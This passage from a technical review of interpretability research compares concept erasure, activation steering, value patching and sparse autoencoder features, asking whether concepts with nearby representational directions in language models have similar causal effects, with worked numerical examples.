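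Directional ablation along v also makes the two averages equal, and both methods move activations only along v, but by different distances. In ablation, the distance depends on the projection v·h, while in LEACE it depends on a measurement of h that gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot.

This difference can decide what happens to a neighbour. Let w be the difference-in-means vector for a second concept, B. After LEACE has erased the first concept, the difference for B is

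w′ = w − v · (vᵀΣ⁻¹w) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

B's difference stays the same if vᵀΣ⁻¹w is zero, which means v and w are orthogonal after whitening. Park and colleagues' causal inner product also uses an inverse covariance, but of the word vectors.

For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 9 and 1, and that v = (3, 1) and w = (3, −1). The cosine between v and w is 0.8, and directional ablation along v shortens w by 40%. Whitening divides the first entry by 3 and leaves the second alone, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are orthogonal, so LEACE leaves w unchanged. A study of these activations would therefore find damage to a close neighbour if it removed the first concept by ablation, but none if it used LEACE, at least in the averages.

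### What erasure leaves behind

Judging erasure also requires checking what remains in the activations. Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find one direction per concept in versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2, at the last vector before the model predicts a word. They then split each activation into a part along the concept's direction and a remainder orthogonal to it. A simple check of the remainder can mislead, as in their toy language, because correlated features may still reveal the concept.

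To break such correlations, they combine the remainder from one context with concept parts from many others, creating activations that the model would not normally produce. They average the model's predictions over these combinations and calculate how much the remainder alone reveals about the concept. They do the same for the concept part, pairing it with many remainders. This gives four ratios, each ideally 1.

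| Ratio | What it measures | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Share of the concept information absent from the remainder | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | Share of the concept information in the concept part | 0.50 |
| Containment | Share of the other information absent from the concept part | 0.77 |
| Stability | Share of the other information kept in the remainder | 0.83 |

"Other information" is the information in the activation about the next word, beyond the concept. A containment of 0.77 means a single direction, out of more than a thousand, carries about a quarter of this information. Guerner and colleagues take this as a sign that the concept is strongly correlated with other features.

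The damage to other information varied by concept. For the distinction between singular and plural verbs in English, erasure was 0.78 in GPT-2 and 0.76 in Llama 2, and stability was about 1 in both, so the models lost almost no other information. For opinions about food in restaurant reviews, erasure in GPT-2 was similar, at 0.74, but stability was only 0.60, so removing the concept also removed 40% of the other information.

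For food, the simple check, in which the remainder keeps its ordinary correlations with the concept part, gives an erasure of 0.27 in GPT-2 instead of 0.74. Most of the information about food that seemed to survive therefore came through correlation. One likely source is the reviewer's opinion of other things, since people who dislike the food may also complain about the service. A researcher who erased one opinion and then tested for it with a probe could wrongly conclude that the erasure had failed, when the probe was detecting a related opinion.

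The study also covered opinions about service, noise and ambience, which would be natural neighbours of opinions about food, but Guerner and colleagues do not report how erasing one opinion affects the others. Their stability ratio pools all other information about the next word, so it cannot show whether erasure removes more information about close concepts than about distant ones.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

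Research on text-to-image models does compare damage to related and unrelated concepts. Developers of these models use concept erasure to stop them from drawing a particular object, person or style. Bui and colleagues erased one concept at a time and measured the effect on the others in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models and Where to Find Them* (2025). They found that the damage was mostly to concepts near the erased one. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara and colleagues, 2025) found that erasure also degraded pictures of concepts that look like the target or are related to it in meaning.

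These methods edit the model's weights, not its activations, so the damage might come from the edit and not from how the original model used the concepts. A simple edit shows how. Suppose a layer multiplies the vector k for a prompt by a weight matrix W, and a developer wants its output for k to change by Δ. The smallest change to the weights that does this is

W′ = W + Δkᵀ / ‖k‖²

For another prompt vector of the same length, the output then changes by Δ times the cosine between the two vectors, so close prompts change most, whatever the later layers do. Steering has the same arithmetic overlap, but here it comes from editing weights. Most erasure methods are more complicated, but a fair test would still need to compare the measured damage with the damage expected from this overlap.

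### Representational independence

Directions that are orthogonal at one layer can still interact in later layers. Suppose a and b are orthogonal, and the next layer adds the projection on a to the projection on b whenever the projection on a is positive. If both projections are 2, the projection on b becomes 4 in the next layer. Ablating a in the first layer does not change the projection on b there, but it makes that projection 2 instead of 4 in the next layer.

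Representational independence is a stricter condition. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's expression (how strongly it is present in the activations) unchanged at every layer. Researchers test this by running the model on the same text with and without the ablation and comparing the second direction's expression at each layer. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that orthogonal directions still altered each other's expression in later layers.

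Satisfying the condition does not guarantee independent behaviour, because the model may also represent the second concept along a direction that the researchers did not measure, and the ablation may change that direction. A violation may also have no effect on behaviour if later layers do not use the direction whose expression changed. The test therefore complements measures of the output.

### Removal compared with steering

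Steering can show that adding A is enough to change B, while removal can show that the model depended on A's direction to produce B. The two methods can give opposite results in a network with simple logic. Suppose a and b are orthogonal directions, the projection on each is 2, and a later layer computes a score for B from the two projections.

| Score for B | Unedited | After ablating a | After pushing a up to 6 |
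|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller projection | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The larger projection | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In the first row, B needs A, but more of A does not increase B, so removing A would show a large cross-effect while steering it upwards would show none. In the second row, A can produce B by itself, but B does not need it because b is already strong enough. The directions are the same in both rows, and their cosine is zero.

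Removal usually leaves the activations closer to normal than steering does, because it takes away only what the input put there, whereas steering can add more of a concept than any text would. But removal can miss a dependency if the network has a second copy of the concept elsewhere, a problem steering does not share. Steering also lets researchers vary the concept's strength, reverse its sign and work with inputs that do not contain it.

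Steering can also succeed with a less exact direction. In both English models, removing the direction erased only about three quarters of the concept information. Yet when Guerner and colleagues replaced the concept part of each activation with concept parts from singular or plural contexts, the models chose the requested verb form almost as accurately as they had originally chosen the correct one. The same method failed for grammatical gender in French, where removing the direction erased 57% of the concept information.

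The average effect of removing A across many texts does not establish that A was necessary in any particular text. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity in a particular text as a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed when A is removed. For instance, if another part of the network compensates once A is removed, B may remain after the ablation even though A produced it in the original run.

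The choice of texts also affects the comparison between steering and removal. Ablating sadness changes little in a text without sadness, and it cannot lower anger in a text without anger. Researchers often steer on neutral texts, so the cross-effect matrices from steering and removal may differ only because the texts differed. Running both interventions on the same texts, each containing both concepts, would rule out this explanation.

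## Patching values and moving between neighbouring values

Some concepts are values of a single variable, such as Monday and Tuesday for the day of the week, or France and Japan for a city's country. These values exclude each other, whereas the emotions that Bigelow and colleagues steered can all be present in one story. Closeness between values is also easy to define, because Tuesday is one step from Monday and three from Friday. Researchers can move a model's activations from one value towards another and check whether the answer passes through the values in between. They can also check whether related variables stay the same, such as a person's year of death when the edit targets the year of birth.

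### Years of birth and death

Heinzerling and Inui ran an early version of this test in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). They asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and recorded its activations at each name, about 30% of the way through the network. They then used partial least squares, a regression method, to find the directions along which the activations varied most closely with the years the model gave. Seven directions together explained 91% of the variation in those years.

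Next, they added multiples of a single direction to the activations for 100 other people. They call this patching, but it is a form of steering. For the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, varying the multiple of one of the directions moved the model's answer in steps from 1880 to 2012.

The researchers measured each effect with a rank correlation between the strength of the push and the number in the answer. The correlation is 1 if every stronger push gives a higher number, and lower if the number sometimes stays the same or falls. For birth-year pushes, the average correlation was 0.84 for the birth year and 0.68 for the death year.

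Pushing along a direction for one numeric property usually moved other numbers too, so this cross-effect may not be specific to close concepts. Across all pairs of different properties, including population, elevation and latitude, the average rank correlation in the 13B model was 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The death year therefore responded only a little more consistently than an average property did. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average was 0.65 for target properties and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use one shared scale from small to large for many quantities, while the larger one also has directions specific to each property, but they say this needs more work to confirm. Rank correlations also ignore size, so a push that moved the birth year by a century and the death year by a decade could give the same correlation for both.

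Some of the side effects may be correct inferences. Popper died in 1994, so a model that gives 2012 as his birth year should also change his death year. Heinzerling and Inui raise this problem, noting that the human lifespan limits the gap between the two years. If changing one such variable also changes the other, the model's directions may overlap, or its answers may be staying consistent.

### Curves through days, months, letters and ages

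Steering along a single direction suits values that lie on a straight line, but days of the week lie around a loop. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested whether steering works better when it follows such curves.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the late-layer activations at the last token over all the questions with that answer, which gave one centroid for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on. They reduced the activations to their 64 main directions of variation and fitted a smooth curve through the centroids.

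They built a second curve from the model's output probabilities, again averaged over the questions with each answer. Before fitting it, they took the square root of every probability, so that the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

distance = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

This distance is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no answer has a nonzero probability in both. On weekday questions, the model puts most of its probability on the correct day and much of the rest on neighbouring days. The output curve therefore forms a loop in calendar order, like the activation curve.

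The central claim is that the two curves are nearly isometric, meaning that distances along one are proportional to distances along the other. The table shows how distances along the output curve correlate with two kinds of distance between activations.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
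| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Distances along the two curves can correlate highly even if neither space keeps neighbouring values together. Suppose every pair of letters from C to Z is exactly one unit apart, so C is no closer to D than to Z. A curve that visits the letters in alphabetical order still makes the route from C to Z about 23 times as long as the route from C to D. If both spaces were like this, distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order when they fitted the curves, so the 0.999 correlation is weak evidence that the model arranges these values in order. The straight-line column is also an uneven comparison, because it sets straight distances between activations against curved distances between outputs.

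The loops for weekdays and months are better evidence because their order comes from the activations, specifically from each centroid's angle in the plane of the two main directions of variation.

To steer the model, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 points on a path from one centroid to another. When the path followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When the path was a straight line, probability jumped between values that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any value of the variable.

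A circle shows why this can happen. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Its distances to the seven days range from 0.81 to 1.22, so it does not clearly correspond to any one day.

Straight-line distance is a good approximation for neighbouring days on the circle, where it is 3% shorter than the distance along the curve. The approximation is much worse for days three steps apart, where the straight line is 28% shorter.

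The researchers measured how far each path deviated from the model's ordinary outputs by summing −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) over the points on the path, where p is the steered output and q is the nearest point on the output curve.

| Task | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths strayed about 2.8 times as far as the curved ones on average. However, curved steering overwrote only the 64 main components of the prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the whole activation with an average, which removed anything specific to the prompt. Some of the difference may come from this loss, and testing a straight path within the same 64 components would show how much.

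A search in the opposite direction largely avoids this problem. The researchers chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line and allowing only 32 components to change. They measured how closely the resulting path matched the activation curve using R², where 1 means that the path lies on the curve. For weekdays, months and letters, the search scored 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, it reached only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line. In three of the four tasks, searching for activations that produce ordinary outputs was therefore enough to recover most of the curve's shape.

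Results were similar in a small video model that predicts the next frame as a simulated car drives up a hill. Straight steering between two positions produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, while curved steering moved the car smoothly. The two curves again agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.99, but this is less convincing than the frames because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities in this task from distances between activations, which guaranteed some agreement.

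### Curvature and off-target effects

Wurgaft and colleagues also suggest that linear steering has off-target effects because it treats a curved space as flat. Their most direct evidence comes from a task with two variables. They assigned 25 unrelated words to a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. Llama's activations came to reflect the grid, and the researchers fitted a curved sheet through them, using the true grid positions as coordinates. Steering along one axis of the sheet moved predictions up or down the grid but not sideways, and steering along the other axis moved them only sideways.

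Straight steering jumped from the starting word to the final one, which is a different fault from changing the row when only the column should change. The comparison consists of plots averaged over five prompts, with no score for how much each method moved the other coordinate.

Curvature also cannot fully explain the cross-effects, because overlapping directions can produce them even in a flat space. Following a curve for sadness would not remove the overlap between sadness and anger.

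*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) also compares curved and straight steering. Its method describes each activation with 20 coordinates, which can depend on products of the activation's entries as well as on the entries themselves. It averages the coordinates separately for examples with and without a trait, and pushes activations along the difference between the two averages. It then converts the result back into an activation and restores the part of the original that the 20 coordinates didn't capture. The same push in these coordinates can move two activations by different amounts and in different directions.

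The researchers tested eight traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The curved method had the larger effect in ten of the 16 comparisons and the linear method in five, with one tie. Some of the differences were large. In Phi, curved steering raised the probability of corrigible answers, which accept correction or shutdown, by 93 percentage points, while linear steering raised it by 2. In Llama, linear steering raised rudeness by 86 points out of 100, while curved steering raised it by 26.

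All these scores measure only the trait the researchers were trying to change, so they don't show whether curved steering has fewer effects on other traits. A fair comparison would match the two methods on the target trait and then score the other traits, as with probe and difference-in-means vectors.

The evidence that these activation spaces are curved also has a weakness. Raval and colleagues trained small networks to compress the activations, divided the length of the shortest path between two points by the straight-line distance, and treated a ratio far from 1 as a sign of curvature. But they measured the path in the units of the activations and the straight line in the units of the compressed coordinates, so even a flat space would have a ratio of 5 if decompression multiplied every coordinate by 5.

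Their test on artificial data is clearer because they set the curvature themselves. The two methods did about equally well at low curvature, but the curved method stayed closer to the data at high curvature. This supports following a curve where one exists, but the data had only one trait, so the test could not measure off-target effects.

### Changing one attribute of a city

A city has several attributes, so researchers can change one and check whether the others change too. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark on this idea and applies it to Llama-2-7B. The benchmark covers the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities, as well as attributes of Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

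Suppose a researcher has found a set of directions that seems to represent a city's continent. The researcher can test these directions using Paris and Tokyo.

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activation at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the continent part of the activation for Paris with the one from Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
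3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the patch has also moved the language.

With several directions, the patching formula becomes

h′ = h(base) + QQᵀ(h(source) − h(base))

where the columns of Q are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. With one column, this is the same as patching a single direction.

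The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the source's value. The Iso score is the share in which the other attributes keep their original values. The final score is the average of the two. If the patch changes Paris's continent to Asia and leaves three of its other five attributes unchanged, Cause is 1, Iso is 0.6 and the final score is 0.8.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains them so that the patch produces the source's value. Their extension, multi-task DAS, also trains them so that the patch leaves the other attributes unchanged. The table gives average percentage scores across all five entity types.

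| What the patch replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions from multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

On questions that the model already answers correctly, a patch that changed nothing would get a final score of 50%, because its Cause would be 0 and its Iso would be 1. The selected SAE features scored slightly below this baseline, and the best method scored only 10 to 16 points above it.

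Some pairs of attributes were easier to separate than others. With plain DAS, patching the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS separated these two attributes much better, and language could be separated from continent. But neither method could separate country from language or latitude from longitude, and the same pairs were difficult for all five methods that used labelled examples.

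Real-world correlation explains this only in part. Country and language are strongly linked, but Huang and colleagues included latitude and longitude as a weakly correlated pair whose answers have the same form. The model may store both as part of one representation of location, or it may use the kind of shared number scale that Heinzerling and Inui proposed. The wrong answers could distinguish these explanations. If a patch for Tokyo's latitude changes the model's output for Paris's longitude, an output near 140 (Tokyo's longitude) would mean the patch carried over the location, while an output near 36 (Tokyo's latitude) would mean it carried over a number.

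For the country directions from multi-task DAS, edits in later layers disturbed the other attributes less, with Iso rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Comparing the angles between the learned sets of directions at each layer would test whether attributes are harder to separate when their directions are closer.

A perfect score is not always the right goal. A city's country determines its continent, so a patch that moves Paris to Japan but leaves it in Europe gets a perfect score even though the result is contradictory. As with Popper's death year, a change in the second attribute may be a consequence of the change in the first.

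These scores cover one 2023 model. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark's city-country task to select SAE features, with language and continent among the controls.

### Patches that use an unusual pathway

A patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion. It arises because the effect of patching along a direction v depends on how much the two prompts differ along v and how strongly later layers respond to v.

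Suppose the activations for the source and the base differ by 10 along a direction g, and a later layer reads only the projection on a direction r. All the directions have length 1. Patching along v then changes the reading by

10 (v·g)(v·r)

If g and r are at right angles, the difference between the prompts has no effect on the layer's reading, so even copying the whole activation doesn't change the reading. But a patch along the direction halfway between g and r changes it by 5, because the patch adds half of the difference along g to the activation along r, where the two prompts were the same.

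| Cosine between g and r | Change from copying the whole activation | Change from patching halfway between g and r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

The halfway direction changes the reading at least as much as any other single direction, so methods such as DAS, which train directions to change the answer, may favour it. If the later layer uses r for a neighbouring concept, the patch can create a cross-effect that never occurs when the model runs normally.

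Testing on new cities does not rule this out, because the halfway patch works on any pair of prompts that differ along g. Heinzerling and Inui's directions are less exposed to the problem, because regression selects directions by how they vary with the answers, not by the effect of editing them.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on RAVEL, argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They said it covers explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The middle row of the table shows why it is hard to separate illusions from real effects. When the cosine is 0.6, the model does use the difference between the prompts, but the halfway patch exaggerates the effect.

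Another reply is to allow only edits that stay close to activations the model produces by itself. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that fitting curves to natural activations helps to exclude artificial explanations. This would work in the example with g and r at right angles, because natural activations never differ along r. A curve through them would not vary along r either, so moving along it could not change the reading. But the protection is incomplete, because their method combines 64 components from the curve with the rest of another prompt's activation, and the model may never produce that combination.

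Researchers can also compare a patch's effect with that of copying the whole activation. When the cosine is 0.6, copying the whole activation changes the reading by 6, and the halfway patch changes it by 8. The full difference between the two prompts accounts for only 6, so the extra 2 comes from the edit.

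## Sparse autoencoder features: similar directions and similar effects

Most of the studies so far compared a handful of concepts that researchers chose in advance. An SAE provides thousands of directions without anyone naming the concepts first, so researchers can test on a much larger scale whether closer directions have more similar effects.

The best-known maps of SAE features come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. It measured closeness by the cosine between decoder directions and found that neighbouring features had related meanings, which it inferred mainly from the texts that activate each feature. Near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, were features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. The paper also steered the model with individual features,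 and steering strongly with the bridge feature made the model claim to be the bridge. But it did not compare the effects of neighbouring features, so its maps are evidence that features with close decoder directions respond to related texts, not evidence about whether they have similar effects.

### One feature, many effects

Comparing two neighbouring features would be easy if each feature always changed the logits in the same direction. Hoang and colleagues tested whether features do this, using three SAEs for the activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has about 65,000 features, but the three use different methods to keep most features inactive. The ReLU SAE is trained with a penalty on activations, as described earlier. The TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features on each input. The Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs and nests smaller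 SAEs inside the large one.

For each feature, the researchers took up to 64 prompts on which it was active and did the following.

1. Replace the model's activation at the token before the answer with the SAE's reconstruction of it, and record the logits.
2. Do the same with a reconstruction that leaves out the feature's contribution.
3. Subtract the first set of logits from the second.

Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so the difference comes only from the feature. Repeating this for every prompt gives a set of logit changes. The edit always points along the feature's decoder direction and varies only in size, so any variation in the direction of the logit changes arises later in the network.

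To classify a cloud, the researchers scaled every logit change to length 1 and averaged the cosines between all pairs. A high average means the feature has a single effect direction. If a cloud failed this test, they checked for other shapes, including a single line with effects pointing both ways, several distinct directions, and a space of only a few dimensions. They classified some of the remaining clouds as diffuse, and others fit no category.

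An automated search on RAVEL's city-country task selected the features in the first group. The table covers those with at least eight usable prompts.

| Shape of the effects | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| One line with both signs, or several distinct directions | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Other structure with few dimensions | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
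| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No shape identified | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Number of features | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Only 25 of these 10,632 features had a single effect direction. The exact proportions are uncertain because a large share of features had no identified shape, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between shapes. But even among TopK features with an identified shape, only 1.9% had a single effect direction.

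The second group consisted of features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts for a task, such as copying the word that followed an earlier sequence or applying a rule about made-up categories. The group had 239 cases across four tasks and three SAEs, counting a feature once for each task in which it met the threshold. Three cases had a single effect direction, three had another low-dimensional structure, 74 were diffuse and 159 had no identified shape.

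These features still affected the model's performance. On one task, removing nine of them from the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues explain that a feature involved in copying helps produce "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so its effect on the logits has to change with the prompt.

The factorisation of causal similarity into co-activation and the cosine between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ assumed that the Jacobian J is the same for every input. If it were, and the edits were small enough for the first-order approximation, each feature's effect, −zJd, would change only in length, so every feature would have a single effect direction. These results show that at least one of those assumptions fails at this layer of Gemma for most of the features whose shape the researchers could identify.

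Steering with a feature also changes the logits in different ways on different texts in Gemma-2-2B, but its effects are more consistent in smaller models. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added the decoder directions of individual features to the activations on many texts. For each feature, Duan averaged the cosine between the logit change on each text and the mean change over all texts. In groups of features tested on new texts, this average was about 0.1 or less in Gemma-2-2B, 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2-small, and 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M. The comparison is rough because Duan used the same steering strength in every model without adjusting for the typical size of its activations.

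### Comparing two clouds

If features rarely have a single effect direction, we have to compare sets of effects to tell whether neighbouring features act similarly, and the result can depend on the method of comparison. In this invented example, two features change two logits on two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Feature 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

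The two features have the same average effect, so the cosine between their averages is 1. Their clouds of effects contain the same two vectors and so have the same shape. But on each prompt, their effects are at right angles, so their causal similarity, which compares effects on the same input, is 0.

Features with the same effects can also be mistaken for unrelated ones. Suppose two copying features both promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Their effects match on each prompt, but they would look unrelated if we compared the first feature's effect on the "apple" prompt with the second's on the "car" prompt.

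A fair comparison therefore has to measure both features' effects on the same prompts. With removal, this is possible only on prompts where both features are active, while steering works on any prompt. Where the prompts can't be matched, a useful baseline is how similar a single feature's effects are across different prompts. If those effects have an average cosine similarity of 0.1, then a similarity of 0.1 with a neighbour's effects on other prompts is not evidence that the two features differ.

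Hoang and colleagues classified each feature's cloud separately, so their results do not show whether neighbouring features have similar clouds. The same measurements could be used to compare any two neighbours that are active on enough of the same prompts.

### Encoders and cross-effects

Cross-effects between SAE features depend on something that decoder cosine leaves out. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair made up of its encoder vector w and its decoder direction d. If a researcher pushes the activations by α along feature 1's decoder direction, the encoder's raw score for feature 2 changes by

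α w₂·d₁

The encoder then sets negative or weak scores to zero. The decoder cosine d₁·d₂ predicts this change only to the extent that the encoder direction w₂ aligns with the decoder direction d₂.

For example, take these two features:

d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6)

w₁ = (1, −1.33) and w₂ = (0, 1.67)

The decoder cosine is 0.8, so the features are close neighbours. In any network, a push along d₁ would move the projection on d₂ by 0.8 per unit. But feature 2 does not become active, because its encoder vector w₂ is orthogonal to d₁ (w₂·d₁ = 0). Likewise, a push along d₂ does not activate feature 1, because w₁·d₂ is 0 apart from rounding.

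Training may favour such encoders, because a feature that switches on whenever its neighbour does can make the reconstruction less accurate. How often this happens varies between SAEs. Liu and Deng report that encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned in the SAEs for Gemma 2, so decoder cosine should predict cross-effects better there than in the example. In general, w₂·d₁ and w₁·d₂ can also differ, so feature 1 can activate feature 2 without feature 2 activating feature 1.

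Liu and Deng used each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to make predictions about tokens without running the model on any text. They multiplied the encoder vectors by the model's token embeddings to predict which input tokens activate a feature, and multiplied the decoder vectors, after normalisation, by the output matrix to predict which tokens the feature promotes. They called a feature semantic if its top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "frozen", "ice" and "freezer".

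In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that were semantic by their decoder directions rose from almost none in the early layers to over 50% in the last layer. The share that were semantic by their encoder vectors was high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model. This suggests that close decoder directions are a better guide to which tokens two features promote in late layers than in early ones, since multiplying by the output matrix skips less of the network there.

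Liu and Deng tested the predictions by removing 100 semantic features per layer in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They removed each feature on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top predicted token. Depending on the layer, 88% to 100% of the features produced a larger change than their comparison feature. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. Weights can therefore predict part of a feature's effect, at least for one token on the prompt that activates the feature most. The test did not cover pairs of neighbouring features or effects on other tokens.

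### Links that decoder cosine misses

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested whether decoder cosine similarity can identify causal links between features of different SAEs. They trained SAEs on three sets of activations in Pythia-160M, a small open model: the residual stream after layer 7, the output of layer 8's MLP, and the residual stream after layer 8. They looked for triples in which a feature after layer 7 and an MLP feature together predicted a target feature after layer 8.

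To test a triple, they took tokens on which the first two features were active, removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured the change in the target. They counted the link as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of the 262,735 triples, 38,125 met this threshold.

In 88.0% of the strong triples, the target's decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with the directions of both other features. In 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4. A search for close decoder directions would therefore have missed most of the links.

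A high cosine was nevertheless a good sign of a link. When the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% of triples were strong, compared with 14.5% overall. But only 6% of the strong triples had a cosine that high.

The third SAE encodes the residual stream immediately after the MLP's output is added, so later layers cannot explain the missed links. If z is the MLP feature's activation, d its decoder direction and w the target's encoder vector, removing the feature changes the target's raw score by −z(w·d). A link can therefore be strong despite a low decoder cosine if the target's encoder vector points in a different direction from its decoder vector, or if z is large. These TopK SAEs also keep only the k strongest features, so removing one contribution can change which features are kept.

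The threshold for a strong link may also be low. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation over all tokens is 0.32, so a fall from 10 to 9.3 would count as strong. In a smaller experiment, removing features after layer 7 changed the MLP features by a median of 40.6 standard deviations, which suggests that the researchers did calculate standard deviations over all tokens.

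Droste and colleagues interpret the links with low cosines as interactions, in which the MLP feature's effect depends on what is already in the residual stream. Their removal test does not establish this, because it covers only tokens where the earlier feature is active. It cannot show whether the MLP feature would have affected the target less without the earlier feature.

Decoder cosine did better in Gemma-3-4B, where the researchers tested the 30,000 highest-ranked triples between layers 21 and 22. Of the 12,139 strong triples, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7. Choosing 30,000 triples by the cosine between MLP feature and target would have found 68.2% of the strong ones. The share of missed links is not directly comparable with Pythia's because the researchers tested only highly ranked triples in Gemma.

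### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell whether a decoder direction matches one. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this problem with a toy network that compresses 32 input features into eight dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network dropped ten of the features and represented the other 22 well. The true directions of those 22 can be read from its weights.

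Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the compressed activations, a good one that keeps four features active and a poor one that keeps 13. For each true feature, Bal found the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the highest cosine with it, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented inputs containing only the true feature, removed the matching SAE feature, and computed

specificity = drop in the true feature's output / average change in the other outputs

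Specificity is high when a removal has its intended effect and little effect on anything else. Across both SAEs, the cosine between the decoder direction and the true direction had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of specificity. Removals were usually more specific when the two directions were closer, but cosine accounted for less than half of the variation. This cosine compares an SAE feature with the thing it represents, so the result does not directly measure whether two neighbouring features share effects.

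In the good SAE, two of the 22 matches had a cosine above 0.9999, but the SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present, so removing it changed nothing. In the poor SAE, removing the matched feature changed nothing in 17 of the 22 cases, for the same reason. The paper's abstract describes these 17 as having passed the usual test, a cosine of at least 0.90. That cannot be right for most of them, because SAEs with this setting passed the test for only about 11% of features.

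The near-perfect matches arise because the toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions to save space. The SAE learns one decoder direction for both features in a pair, but its encoder lets only positive values through, so the SAE feature responds to only one of them.

Steering can still affect the second member. For one such pair, steering backwards along the decoder direction raised the second member's output 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. Researchers would therefore conclude that the SAE feature had nothing to do with the second member or that it was an excellent match, depending on whether they only removed the feature or only steered with it.

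These cases count as close matches only if the sign of the cosine is ignored. With the sign included, the cosine is close to −1, and there is no reason to expect the SAE feature to respond. When Bal retrained both SAEs in a controlled software environment, all five inactive matches with a cosine of at least 0.90 came from opposite pairs. A different build of the software added one inactive match, with a cosine of 0.924, that did not come from an opposite pair. The encoder's score for that feature fell just short of the 13 strongest, so the feature stayed inactive despite its closely matching decoder direction.

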